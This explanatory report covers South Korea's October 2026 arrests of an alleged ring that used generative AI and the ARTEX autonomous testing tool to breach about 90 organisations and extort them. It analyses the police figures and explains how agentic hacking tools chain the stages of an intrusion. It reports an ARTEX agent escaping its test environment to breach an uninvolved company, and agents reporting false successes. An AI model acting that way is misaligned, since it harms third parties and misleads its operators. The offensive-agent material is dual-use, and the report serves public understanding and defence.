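# South Korea's October 2026 arrests of an AI-assisted cybercrime ring

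## The October 2026 arrests and the terms needed to follow them

On 26 October 2026 the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency announced that it had caught seven people on suspicion of breaking into the computer systems of about 90 South Korean organisations. Police say the group took some 8.2 million records between September 2025 and October 2026 from hospitals, universities, private academies, golf courses and others, and demanded money from some of the victims to keep the data private. About 60 of the break-ins happened within roughly six weeks, police say, after the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, began to make heavy use of generative AI (software that writes text and computer code on request). The case made news because of this use of AI. Police said they had never before caught anyone in South Korea for large-scale hacking with generative AI, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹'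 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, a report for the technology site ZDNet Korea.

The "first" applies to catching suspects, since attacks of this kind were in the news before Seoul police presented one. A series of break-ins at South Korean banks came to light on 30 September, and officials suspected AI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Smalley (2026) wrote in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least seven financial institutions had reportedly exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. On 6 October the country's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". Three days later, The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) put the number of banks under investigation at nine.

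Officials believe the bank attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China, and police say the alleged ringleader used it too. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), a report in the daily Segye Ilbo, presents this overlap as one of its main points. The shared tool does not make any of the seven a suspect in the bank cases.

Police count each stolen item of personal or internal data as one record, so one person could account for several of the 8.2 million records. For example, someone might play golf at one victim's course and send a child to another victim's academy.

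### How the news travelled

The daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문, 2026) published *AI만 있으면 나도 해커” 대기업도 털렸다…“돈 안주면 개인정보 유출” 협박* online at 12:08 on 26 October. The headline begins, roughly, "With just AI, I'm a hacker too". At 3:03 that afternoon, The Korea Times (2026) carried an English version from Yonhap, the national news agency, titled *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*. 박's longer account followed the next morning. Later on 27 October, 何 (2026) retold the case in Chinese for readers in Taiwan in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, and Ticong (2026) covered it for the English-language security trade press in *Hackers Steal 8.2M Records From 90 South Korean Organizations*.

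The Risky Bulletin, a cybersecurity newsletter with an international readership, covered the case on 28 October, about fifty hours after Seoul Shinmun. *Moldova takes down 80+ public services after cyberattack* (Cimpanu, 2026) led with a breach of Moldovan government systems and listed the Korean case beneath the headline as "South Korea arrests AI-assisted cybercrime ring". The summary of the podcast edition, *Moldovan public services crippled by cyberattack* (Cimpanu, 2026), mentions the case in a single clause with nearly the same wording. Neither line adds a fact to what police had announced two days earlier.

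Reports of the arrests differ on some details. The English Yonhap story has 38 organisations that "suffered losses", but 박 reports that 38 received demands for money and only one paid. The differences in how the alleged ringleader is described matter more. Korean headlines presented him as someone with no training in computing, and 何 adds that he studied art and sport and told investigators he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs. But 박, 何 and The Korea Times also report that he had worked for a security company, carrying out practice attacks. 박 says he did this for three years, starting in 2019. By these accounts, he was not the beginner that the headlines suggested.

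All the reports also rely on what Seoul police announced, so the figure of 8.2 million is a single police count even when five outlets print it.

### What "AI-assisted" covers

The security company had employed the alleged ringleader to do penetration tests, which are authorised simulated attacks that look for weaknesses. Korean reports call this "mock hacking". A hospital, for example, might pay a security company to spend a week trying to get into its appointment system and then list the ways in. The tester uses much the same techniques as a criminal but has the owner's permission, and nothing in the software shows whether that permission was given.

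Programs have done some of the more routine work for decades. A vulnerability scanner checks websites or systems against a list of known weaknesses. Software makers publish the flaws they have repaired, but many site owners are slow to install the repairs, so a scanner might report that a golf club's booking site still runs a version with a well-known flaw. Somebody then has to check whether the flaw is really there, work out how to exploit it, and search the system for anything worth taking. Police say the alleged ringleader worked this way at first, running a scanner himself.

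Generative AI comes in where the scanner stops. The kind that writes text is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text a user gives it. It can write a polite letter to a landlord on request, and it can also write computer code, because its training text includes a great deal of code. But a language model alone only produces text, so a person must run the code, read any error message and ask the model again.

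A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write and run code in repeated steps towards a goal. Suppose a shop's web form keeps rejecting valid phone numbers. The owner describes the fault, and the agent opens the relevant files, changes a line, runs the form and reads any error. It keeps trying changes until the form works or it gives up. The owner doesn't need to understand any of these steps. Software firms use such agents every day for ordinary work.

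In an autonomous penetration-testing tool, language models use the same kind of loop to plan and carry out a penetration test with little human direction. Companies usually hire experts for this work, as 何 explains. ARTEX is one such tool, and police say the alleged ringleader combined it with a coding agent from the end of August 2026.

An AI-assisted intrusion is a break-in to a computer system in which a person uses AI for some or most of the technical steps. The term covers both a skilled intruder who asks a chatbot to explain an error message and a person who types in a target's address and leaves the AI to work unattended. The Risky Bulletin's label and the police statement that about 60 break-ins involved generative AI could each describe either case.

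Police say the group broke in to commit data extortion, which means demanding money in return for not publishing stolen data. For example, a thief might copy a clinic's patient list, email the clinic a sample as proof, and name a price. Unlike an attacker who scrambles a victim's files and sells the key, the thief leaves the clinic able to work as before, so its only reason to pay is fear of publication. Police say the group asked for 360 million won in total, which The Korea Times converts to $272,000.

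### What "arrested" covers

English-language reports on Korean police work use "arrested" in more than one sense. Financial News' *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months* (2026) reports 26,130 suspects "caught" and 1,884 "arrested", so about 7% of those caught were arrested. Kim's *10 members of Cambodia-based investment fraud ring arrested; 9 detained*, about a Seoul police case, uses "arrested" for all ten suspects and "detained" for the nine kept in custody. A headline about seven arrests could therefore mean that all seven people were kept in custody or, as in the October 2026 case, that only one was.

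The Korean terms are more exact:

| Korean term | What it means | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 검거 (*geomgeo*) | Police have identified and caught a suspect, whether or not they hold him afterwards | All seven |
| 체포 (*chepo*) | Police take a suspect into custody | The alleged ringleader, on 15 October |
| 구속 (*gusok*) | The authorities keep a suspect in custody on a judge's warrant while the case goes on | The alleged ringleader |
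| 송치 (*songchi*) | Referral: police hand the suspect and the case file to prosecutors | The alleged ringleader, on 23 October; the other six as well, according to 박 |
| 기소 (*giso*) | Indictment: prosecutors bring formal charges before a court | Nobody, as of the announcement |

Accounts of what happened to the other six differ. 박 reports that police referred them to prosecutors without detention. The Korea Times describes them as "facing further questioning", and 何 writes that police would continue pursuing them, which is hard to reconcile with an announcement that police had caught all seven. 박's account is the most specific and probably the most reliable. It is also compatible with Yonhap's English wording, since suspects can still face questioning after their case goes to prosecutors.

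At referral, police have presented their case to prosecutors, but no court has heard it. Prosecutors may indict, ask for more investigation or drop the matter. A Justice Ministry release, 법무부's *해외 해킹 조직의 총책급 범죄인, 태국에서 범죄인인도* (2026), shows the gap between stages in the case of another alleged hacking ring. One of that ring's alleged leaders arrived in South Korea from Thailand on 22 August 2025. Prosecutors indicted him, in detention, on 16 September, and the trial was still running in May 2026. Suspects who are not detained can also be indicted. In an older case about hacked computers in internet cafés, prosecutors detained two suspects and indicted two others on the same charges without detaining them, according to Lee's *210,000 PCs in Nationwide PC Bangs Hacked*.

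The Seoul police agency's cyber investigation division had been on the case since a victim complained in June. The file went to what 박 calls the 공소청, the new prosecution office that replaced South Korea's old prosecution service. Its prosecutors decide whether to indict and argue the case in court. The same reform gave the investigation of certain serious crimes to a separate body, the 중수청, and the boundaries were still unsettled that October. 서울신문's *6일 만에야… ‘AI 해킹’ 수사팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reported that police in the bank cases took six days to open a formal investigation with a team of 28. Even then, they did not know whether they had to notify the 중수청 and were waiting for the financial regulator to interpret the rule.

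### The claim about one attacker

Seoul police concluded from the case that large-scale hacking no longer takes a professional group and that AI is lowering the barrier to entry into cybercrime, according to 박's report. In 何's stronger version, attacks on this scale used to need a whole hacking organisation, but one hacker with AI can now carry them out in a short time.

This claim compares what the alleged ringleader did with AI to what he would have done without it. Police can count the first, but nobody observed what he would have done without AI over the same six weeks, with three years of professional practice and the same poorly defended targets. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning the improvement in what an attacker achieves with AI over what the same attacker achieves without it. Police also caught seven people, so the "one hacker" claim makes sense only if it is about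 the technical work of breaking in, which police attribute to the ringleader, and leaves aside whatever the other six contributed to the scheme.

With those qualifications, the police claim can be assessed using evidence on whether AI let one person do what used to take a group.

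## The police account of the break-ins, the extortion and the investigation

Korean reports call the alleged ringleader only "A". *AI로 개인정보 90곳 해킹…820만건 빼내고 "돈 안 주면 유출" 협박까지* (최, 2026), a report in the daily Financial News, gives the fullest account of what police say he and the others did, and includes a police diagram of who did what. Other reports add details about the victims and some of the dates.

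### The alleged ringleader's background

A, 32, was about 25 when he began carrying out practice attacks for the security company in 2019. He left in 2022. Police date the first break-in to September 2025, and none of the reports covers the three years in between.

The Korea Times says he also learned to hack at the security company where he worked. Both accounts are probably true, since he could have picked up the basics on his own from videos and blogs and then learned much more in three years of daily practice. His job is better established, because police could check it against the company's records, while the story of the videos and blogs seems to rest on his own word.

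The Korean word behind the "no training" headlines is 비전공자, literally "non-major", meaning someone who took a degree in a different subject. Every account of him fits that description. 何's statement that he studied "art and sport" is probably a translation of 예체능, a Korean umbrella term for arts, music and physical education. If so, he may not have studied both.

### The break-ins and the victims

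Police say A began attacking a much wider range of organisations after he switched from his scanner to generative AI at the end of August 2026. 何 reports that A attacked 60 organisations in this second phase, which lasted 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October. 박 gives the period as a little over 40 days and says the break-ins ended in the first ten days of October. Police searched A's home on 13 October, which probably explains the small difference. 何's end date may be the day the search stopped the attacks, with the last successful break-in some days earlier.

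박 gives police counts for four types of victim. The last row of the table is the totals (about 90 organisations and 8.2 million records) minus those four counts.

| Type of victim | Organisations | Records taken |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance sellers | 3 | 3.22 million |
| Funeral-plan firms | 3 | 1.43 million |
| Golf courses | 21 | 1.20 million |
| Private academies | 12 | 0.99 million |
| All others, including hospitals, universities and affiliates of large companies | About 50 | About 1.4 million |

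Over half of the records came from six firms that sell insurance or funeral plans, although most headlines led with the hospitals and academies. According to 何, one funeral firm lost 1.22 million records, which leaves about 0.2 million for the other two funeral firms. The academies are private schools where children take extra lessons, and 何 notes that some of their data concerned minors.

Funeral-plan customers pay in advance, usually in instalments, for funerals that may be decades away, so the firms keep their personal details for a long time. In June 2026 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published the results of an inspection of three of the largest firms, each holding at least 400 billion won in customers' advance payments. 뉴스토마토's *개보위, 상조업체 3곳 사전 실태점검…회원정보 보관·계정관리 미흡* (2026) reports that the inspectors found data on former members that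 the firms should already have destroyed, and long-unused accounts that still had access to the systems. The commission had begun the inspection in January, after leaks at two other funeral-plan companies, one in 2024 and one that same month.

The reports don't connect those three firms with the three in the police count, so there is no basis for treating them as the same. The inspection is useful only as background on why a funeral company might hold over a million records.

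The victims remain anonymous. 최, 박 and 何 describe them by type, and none of the three quotes an organisation confirming that it lost data. The table's figures therefore come from the police alone, though so far none of the three has reported a victim disputing them.

최 describes all 8.2 million records as personal information, but The Korea Times and 서울신문 include internal company material in the total, so it is unclear how many of the records concern people.

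### The demands for money

According to the police diagram, A did the hacking and sent the threatening emails, and his accomplices then phoned and texted the victims to demand payment. *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report for the security site SecurityLab, adds that the callers spoke to the companies' employees.

Besides threatening to release the data, the group warned, according to 최, that a publicly known leak would damage the company's image and lead to fines and lawsuits for compensation. The group was thus using data protection law to pressure its victims. A golf course whose members' details leak has to deal with its regulator and may be sued by its members, and the group was offering to spare it both. The offer was a poor one, since a company that pays cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy.

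Police say one of the accomplices, a person in his or her twenties whom 박 calls "B", gave instructions for the crime over Telegram. Neither 박 nor 최 says who received them. The most likely recipients are the callers, because police say the other five accomplices took part in the threats. If so, B managed the callers while A broke into systems and wrote the emails, and "ringleader" may overstate how much of the extortion A ran himself. However, police do use that word, and they may have evidence they have not made public.

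The 360 million won averages about 9.5 million won (some $7,000) for each of the 38 organisations that received demands. Only one organisation paid, and it gave the group 300,000 won (roughly $230).

The Korea Times says 38 entities "suffered losses". They must be these same organisations, since the sentence gives the same total demand. The wording probably comes from 피해, a Korean word for harm of any kind, including financial loss. Korean reports use it for all 90 or so victims.

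Police say the group made so little money because they caught it quickly. That can only be part of the explanation, because the break-ins had been going on for about nine months before the first complaint reached the Seoul police, and the group had apparently earned almost nothing in that time. The arrests would explain more if most of the demands came late, but the reports do not say when the demands were made. The victims may also have refused to pay.

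The figures for demands and takings are also minimums. 최 reports that police are looking into whether some companies received threats, or paid, without reporting it. A company that pays for secrecy has good reason not to tell the police. Still, investigators have A's computer and the accounts he used for the threats, and a large hidden income would probably have left some trace there.

About 50 organisations lost data without, as far as police know, receiving a demand at all. The dates of the arrests suggest one reason.

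### The investigation

After the first complaint in June 2026, reports of break-ins by the same method came in from around the country, and in August police merged them into one investigation. Merging such cases helps because each victim sees only its own loss. Investigators can connect an academy's leaked pupil list to a golf course's leaked membership list by comparing how the intruder got in and the contents of the emails.

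Police first caught the people who had made the threats. They found five accomplices one after another between July and September, and caught B in early October. The remaining suspect was A, whom they identified by analysing records of the hacking.

By 31 August, when the AI phase began, police had been investigating for over two months and had already caught at least one of the accomplices. A's fastest run of break-ins therefore took place while the group around him was shrinking. Either he did not know about the arrests or they did not deter him. So many victims may never have received a demand because few people were left to phone them by late September, although A could still send emails himself. This is a guess from the dates, and police have not offered it as an explanation.

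The last steps came close together:

- On 13 October police searched A's home in Seoul.
- On 15 October they arrested him, and he went into detention two days later, according to Antipov.
- On 23 October they referred him to prosecutors.
- On 26 October they announced the case.

The date of the search comes from the caption to a police photograph in 최's report. The report's text mentions the arrest before the search but does not date the search, so a reader could conclude that police went to the home only after arresting him. The caption is more specific, and 何's end date for the break-ins agrees with it. If the caption is right, police arrested the occupant two days after entering the home. None of the reports explains the delay.

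The 23 October referral covers only the victims that had reported a break-in. Police say they will keep investigating the rest, and they are also looking for more victims and accomplices, and for any proceeds.

박 reports that police also used generative AI in the investigation, through an analysis system they built on their internal network. With an internal system, officers do not have to send case files to an outside company's chatbot, which would be awkward in any investigation and especially in one about leaked personal data. 박 does not say what the system analysed. Server logs and stolen customer lists would suit it because they are long and repetitive. There is no basis for saying how much the system contributed to the arrests.

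### What the evidence consists of

Police traced A through the victims' access logs. Such logs normally record the time of each connection, the network address it came from and what the visitor requested. If the same address or pattern of requests appears at several victims, investigators have reason to think one intruder visited them all, and they can ask the company that provides the address who was using it. However, an address identifies only a connection or a rented machine, and someone other than the registered customer may have been using it.

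The items police secured at the home include a computer used for the hacking, hacking tools and the accounts used for the threats, according to 최. Finding the tools and the accounts in the same place ties the break-ins to the extortion much more closely than logs could. The police photograph shows officers examining generative AI running on the computer. It supports the claim that he used such software, but not which of the 90 or so break-ins involved it.

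Police also have the stolen data, according to Antipov. They are checking whether anyone has used it for other crimes or posted it on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. At the time of the announcement, they had not reported finding any of it there.

The figure of 8.2 million comes from digital forensic material and from A's own statements to police, and the reports do not separate the two. This may not matter much for most purposes, because investigators could count the entries without his help if the customer lists were on his computer. His statements would matter more for matching the lists to companies, or for break-ins that left no files behind. A court would presumably want to know which parts of the total can be established without his statements, particularly for victims that have never reported anything.

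It is uncertain whether police had referred all six accomplices to prosecutors. 박 states that they had, but 최 and Antipov both write that the six were under investigation without detention, and neither mentions a referral. Police may have referred only some of the six by then, since they caught the first in July and the last in October. Until prosecutors say more, it is safe to say only that the six were free and under investigation in late October.

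何 says police would continue to pursue the six, but 최 reports that police were looking for *additional* accomplices. 何 has probably confused the two groups.

### How far the "first in Korea" claim goes

Police say this is the first case in South Korea in which they caught a suspect over large-scale hacking and theft of personal data that misused generative AI, according to 최's report, which gives the claim slightly more fully than 박's. The claim doesn't rule out earlier arrests over small attacks, or suspects whose use of AI investigators never noticed. Police can be reasonably sure that someone used a chatbot or an agent only when they have the person's computer or unusually informative logs.

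Some retellings change the scope of the police claim. 何 writes that this was the first time South Korea had broken up a large AI-assisted hacking operation, which is close enough. Antipov writes that it was the first capture of an alleged *organiser* of mass hacking with generative AI. His version would allow for a lesser figure having been caught earlier in another case, but the Korean wording does not suggest that police meant to allow for that.

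In 2023 police in South Jeolla, a south-western province, caught 13 people and detained seven of them in a case with a similar number of records to the Seoul one. The Asia Business Daily's *All Members of Criminal Organization Arrested* reports that they were accused of hacking 425 websites, more than four times the number in the Seoul case, and selling about 8.5 million pieces of customer information. They allegedly took orders for hacking over social media and sold what they found, while the Seoul group tried to sell the data back to the organisations that held it.

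Stealing millions of records doesn't require a group of that size either. In February 2026 the Seoul police referred two teenagers to prosecutors over a break-in at the city's public bicycle scheme, which exposed data on more than 4.5 million subscribers. The two were in middle school at the time of the break-in, according to Financial News' *Teen Suspects Behind Breach of 4.62 Million Seoul Bike Users’ Data* (2026), and one reportedly told investigators that he had done it to show off. From a single system, the boys got more than half as many records as police attribute to A and his accomplices. The number of records stolen depends heavily on how much the victim had stored, so the 8.2 million total is a poor measure of the attacker's skill or tools. The number of organisations breached and the time it took to get into them are better measures.

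## How coding agents and autonomous testing tools carry out an intrusion

Police say A first ran a vulnerability scanner by hand and, from late August 2026, used ARTEX with a coding agent. Both methods follow the stages of an ordinary penetration test, but they differ in how much of the work the software does.

### The stages of a penetration test

Blue Lane, an invented company with a dozen swimming pools, hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could access its members' details.

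| Stage | What a scanner does | What a person had to do | What an agent can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the target | Checks the addresses that the tester enters | Work out which websites and systems Blue Lane has, including forgotten ones | Run the same searches and keep a list of the results |
| Finding a weakness | Compares each site with its list of known flaws | Look for mistakes peculiar to this company, such as a page that shows one member another's bookings | Make the same comparison, and also read pages and code for unusual mistakes |
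| Testing it | Sometimes runs a simple check | Confirm that the flaw is real and discard false alarms | Try a check, read the reply, adjust and try again |
| Gaining access | Usually nothing | Turn the flaw into a way in | Write and run the code for this, if the flaw is of a kind it can handle |
| Locating data | Nothing | Look around the system and recognise what matters | Search the files and sort what it finds |
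| Reporting | Lists possible flaws | Explain how the test went and what to repair | Draft the report from its own log |

A thief's work differs mainly at the end, when he copies the data and writes a demand instead of a report.

With only a scanner, A would have had to do most of the later stages himself, which his three years as a tester would have prepared him to do. The work was slow even for experts. *Robot Hacking Games*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the search for flaws as labour-intensive, with experienced developers poring over code for ways to break it. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* explains that testers also had to carry results from one specialised program to the next by hand, often following written checklists.

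Newer tools link the stages. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes a free tool that points a coding agent at a target and takes it through discovery, searching for weaknesses and reporting. Each stage uses the results of the one before, and no one has to step in between them.

PentestGPT controls the coding agent itself, but an attacker can also run a testing tool and a coding agent side by side. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the bank attacker apparently did this, with one language model behind ARTEX and others in separate coding-agent sessions. 박 does not say how A combined the two. A coding agent would be useful for jobs that ARTEX handled badly, such as writing a small program for one awkward website or organizing stolen files, but this is a guess.

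### The agent's loop

A coding agent and an autonomous penetration-testing tool both work by repeating four steps:

1. The language model reads the goal and a log of everything so far, and proposes a next step.
2. A tool carries out the step, for instance by requesting a web page or running a short program.
3. The software adds the result to the log as text.
4. The model reads the result and keeps, changes or abandons its plan.

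The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of ideas or hits the operator's limit on time or money.

At Blue Lane, a scan suggests that the booking site has a well-known flaw. The model proposes a harmless check, which shows that someone fixed the flaw months ago. A scanner alone would have left the false alarm for the tester to sort out. The agent drops the idea and returns to its log, which includes an old staff rota website that gives an odd error message. The model proposes a possible cause, and a tool tests it and rules it out. The fourth attempt shows that outsiders can read a page meant for managers.

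A competent tester could do all of these steps, but would have to read every reply and decide what to do next, perhaps two hundred times in a day, and most of the replies would not be useful.

Victims can also see the loop. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists typical signs of an agent: making decisions faster than a person, quickly altering failed requests, and using newly discovered login details.

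Larger tools divide the loop among several agents. In PentAGI, an open-source tool, one agent receives the goal and coordinates three others: one gathers information, one plans the attack and one runs the commands. All four may be the same language model with different instructions. This keeps each agent's task short, so the one running commands doesn't need to read everything the information-gathering agent found.

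### Why one operator can attack many targets

The loop mainly saves the operator's attention. As an invented example, suppose a skilled tester needs two working days for a company like Blue Lane. Sixty such companies would take him 120 working days, or about half a year. If an agent does most of the work and he spends half an hour on each company, setting the goal and checking the results, all sixty take him 30 hours. The real saving depends on how often the agent succeeds without help. Agents can also work on several companies at once and through the night.

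A criminal gains more from this than a tester does, because a tester has to examine the company that hired him, however hard it is to get into. A thief who will take anyone's customer list can start agents on several hundred companies and ignore those that resist. Even an agent that fails nine times out of ten, too often to be a good tester, could therefore find a thief plenty of victims.

Experts who have followed the recent attacks think AI tools save attackers a lot of work. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found small groups can now run several campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, said in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) that the bank attacks took days and would have taken human hackers weeks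 or months. Both judgments are based on observing attacks, so neither is a measurement of how much AI helped the attackers.

### Where agents fail

An agent can report a success that never happened. It might mistake a page of sample data for a real customer list, or treat an error page as proof of access. If nothing checks the claim, it enters the log and later steps build on it. Someone therefore has to check the results, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

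Agents also lose track of what they have done. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long test produces more than that, so a detail from the first hour may be missing when it becomes useful in the fifth. The original version of *PentestGPT* divided the test among three modules, largely to reduce this loss (Deng et al., 2024). Later tools keep organised findings outside the model, which helps, but the model still has to look up the right finding at the right moment.

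Agents have more trouble with software that a company wrote for itself, because the model was trained on few examples of it. Such software may still contain simple mistakes, and an agent can find some of them by trial and error. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected side systems, such as supplier portals and old services. ARTEX also sends many rapid requests, which may set off alarms. Those alarms should help a bank, but they are of little use to a small company with nobody watching them at night.

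A prepared target can attack the agent by sending back hostile content, because the agent has to read and act on what it receives. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams made a targeted system run its own code inside the part of ARTEX that holds the operator's login details.

Agents also don't always stay where their operators put them. A researcher was using ARTEX in an isolated test environment when the agent got out and broke into a sales application belonging to WorkOS, a software company that had no part in the test. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researcher deleted the customer data the agent had taken.

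People also still have to choose the victims, judge what their data is worth, set a price and decide when to give up. Zorz describes one large spying campaign in which a human operator steered the ARTEX agents at important points. Breaking into a golf course's computers faster does not persuade it to pay, and police say people made the threatening calls in the Seoul case.

### ARTEX's origin and design

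A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 26 July 2026. Zorz gives that date and the FBI also says July, but Greig says August. According to Greig, the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

The operator runs ARTEX on his own server and controls it through a web console, where he enters a target and an objective in ordinary language. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, describes how a planner agent then breaks the objective into tasks and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX stores the results in a shared graph, which maps the items found and the links between them. For Blue Lane, the graph might link the rota website to the server it runs on, and that server to the members' database. Workers that start later can look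 up what the others have found. The operator can also add his own tools.

ARTEX sends its prompts to an outside language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI says that attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly use small, cheap DeepSeek models, which are capable enough and have few restrictions. Price matters to someone running many agents because each turn of the loop costs money. An operator who loses access to one model can connect another, which limits what any single AI company can do about misuse.

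Autumn-27 said the tool was for authorised tests within an agreed scope, but it is up to the operator to respect that.

AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026), a Reuters story, calls ARTEX open source without naming a licence. Open-source licences normally let anyone copy, change and pass on the code, and people who already have a copy keep those rights even if the developer later closes the project. On 8 October the developer, Autumn-27, took the code down, said there would be no more public versions, and denied responsibility for illegal use. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes the developer as calling such use "entirely counter to my original intent".

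If A used ARTEX from the time he began using generative AI, he had it about five weeks after its release, when few other people were using it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared on the open internet in August. That count excludes private installations, and 박 does not date A's first use of ARTEX separately from his first use of generative AI. Even so, finding a new Chinese-language tool that early suggests that A kept up with the field, which fits a former tester better than a beginner.

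### The dispute over publishing such tools

Defenders have good reason to want tools like ARTEX, because most small companies can't afford regular tests by experts, and an agent that finds a flaw before a criminal does may save a company from extortion. WorkOS began testing its own systems with ARTEX after the researcher's agent broke in. Lee Eog-weon, the head of South Korea's Financial Services Commission, told parliament that the country had no choice but to use AI against AI attacks, and the government is considering loosening network rules to let banks do this.

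Security professionals have long faced this problem. Zorz compares ARTEX to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two older testing tools that criminals adopted. Those tools required an operator who understood each stage of an intrusion. An operator needs less of that understanding with an autonomous tool, so its release probably helps unskilled criminals more than the older releases did. In 2025 the security firm Straiker raised a similar concern about Villager, an AI testing tool apparently from China. The Hacker News (2025) described Villager as easy for attackers to build into their work.

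Warnings to users have done little to prevent misuse. CyberStrikeAI, another open-source tool, came with instructions to use it only on systems that users owned or had permission to test, but attackers used it anyway. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the project in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later. Independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026).

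Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop its spread either. Someone published an English translation on the day the original disappeared. Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles on the open internet between June and 24 November, only 831 of which had appeared before the removal. By late October, the South Korean security company AhnLab and 최 (2026), in *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산*, had found at least 50 copies and variants, five of them in Korean. The Korean versions are relevant to the police claim about lower barriers because local users don't have to use Chinese menus.

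The Hacker News notes that these counts include many consoles belonging to researchers and authorised testers, and that a console counts twice if it moves to a new address. 최 says that some variants are for legitimate research and that nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack with any of them. The security company CrowdStrike had linked ARTEX to a bank attack the day before its removal, and that publicity is a likelier cause of the tool's popularity than the removal itself.

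Estimates of how far the code had spread by then are also hard to reconcile. Zorz reports that the project had more than 12,000 forks, which are linked copies on GitHub, by the time it closed. The FBI estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it in its first ten weeks. Popular projects usually have more stars than forks, as the English translation does, so the 12,000 figure may include copies made later. By either estimate, too many people had the code for anyone to recall it.

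A developer could give the next tool to known testing companies first, so that they could repair some systems before criminals had a copy, although a golf course with no security staff would probably not benefit. One developer's restraint would also have a limited effect, because PentAGI was already online before June 2026 and A could have found a substitute for ARTEX when he changed his method. AhnLab therefore advises companies to check their defences at every stage of an attack rather than concentrate on detecting ARTEX.

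## What the police figures show about AI's contribution

Seoul police conclude from the case that generative AI multiplied the pace of A's break-ins and is making it easier for people to get into cybercrime. Their published figures mostly concern the pace of the break-ins.

### The change of pace

Police attribute about 60 of the roughly 90 break-ins to the AI phase, which leaves about 30 for the time before it. If the earlier phase ran from 1 September 2025 to 30 August 2026, it lasted 364 days, and A broke into about one organisation every 12 days. The AI phase lasted 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October, and A averaged 1.36 break-ins a day, about 16.5 times the earlier rate. At that earlier rate, he would have broken into three or four organisations in those 44 days.

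Only 何 gives both dates, but the Korean reports nearly confirm them. 박 also puts the change in late August, and counting back his 40-odd days from the police search on 13 October gives the end of August. 최's wording, "from August", could mean a start up to four weeks earlier, but that is hard to reconcile with 박's figure.

The number of victims is also approximate. Korean reports put it at 90여 ("ninety-odd") and The Korea Times reported "over 90", so A probably broke into slightly more than 30 organisations before the AI phase. The table shows how much changing one assumption at a time affects the ratio.

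| Assumption | Break-ins per day before | Break-ins per day with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 victims, 60 of them from 31 August to 13 October | 0.082 | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| The last break-in was on 10 October | 0.082 | 1.46 | 17.8 |
| The AI phase began on 25 August | 0.084 | 1.20 | 14.3 |
| The AI phase began on 1 August | 0.090 | 0.81 | 9.0 |
| The first break-in was on 30 September 2025 | 0.090 | 1.36 | 15.2 |
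| There were 99 victims | 0.107 | 1.36 | 12.7 |
| 55 of the 90 belong to the AI phase | 0.096 | 1.25 | 13.0 |
| 65 of the 90 belong to the AI phase | 0.069 | 1.48 | 21.5 |

Moving five victims from one phase to the other changes the ratio a lot because it raises one rate and lowers the other. But the ratio would still be about six even if there were 99 victims, the first break-in was on 30 September and the AI phase began on 1 August. If the police counts are roughly right, A did speed up a great deal.

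### Why the ratio does not measure the effect of AI

Police have no comparison group, so they can only compare A with himself a few months earlier, and AI may not have been the only thing that changed in that time.

He may have spent more time on break-ins. If he worked on them one day a week in the first phase and every day in the second, his pace per day worked would have risen only about 2.4 times, and the extra days would account for the rest of the increase.

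He had also been breaking into systems for almost a year by late August, and had probably learned which methods worked and built up a list of likely targets. Experience usually builds gradually, so a sudden jump at the end of August would suggest that the new tools were responsible. The published figures give only one total for each phase, so they can't show whether there was a sudden jump. If 20 of the 30 earlier break-ins happened between June and the end of August, A's rate just before the AI phase was already 0.22 a day, and the jump was about sixfold.

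박 reports that A also began attacking indiscriminately once he was using AI heavily. Attacking indiscriminately would produce more victims with any tool, although agents make it easier to do. Police have not said how many attacks failed in either phase. Sixty break-ins from 100 attempts would mean that the tools worked on most of the sites he tried, while 60 from 6,000 would mean that he attacked a very large number of sites and got into few of them.

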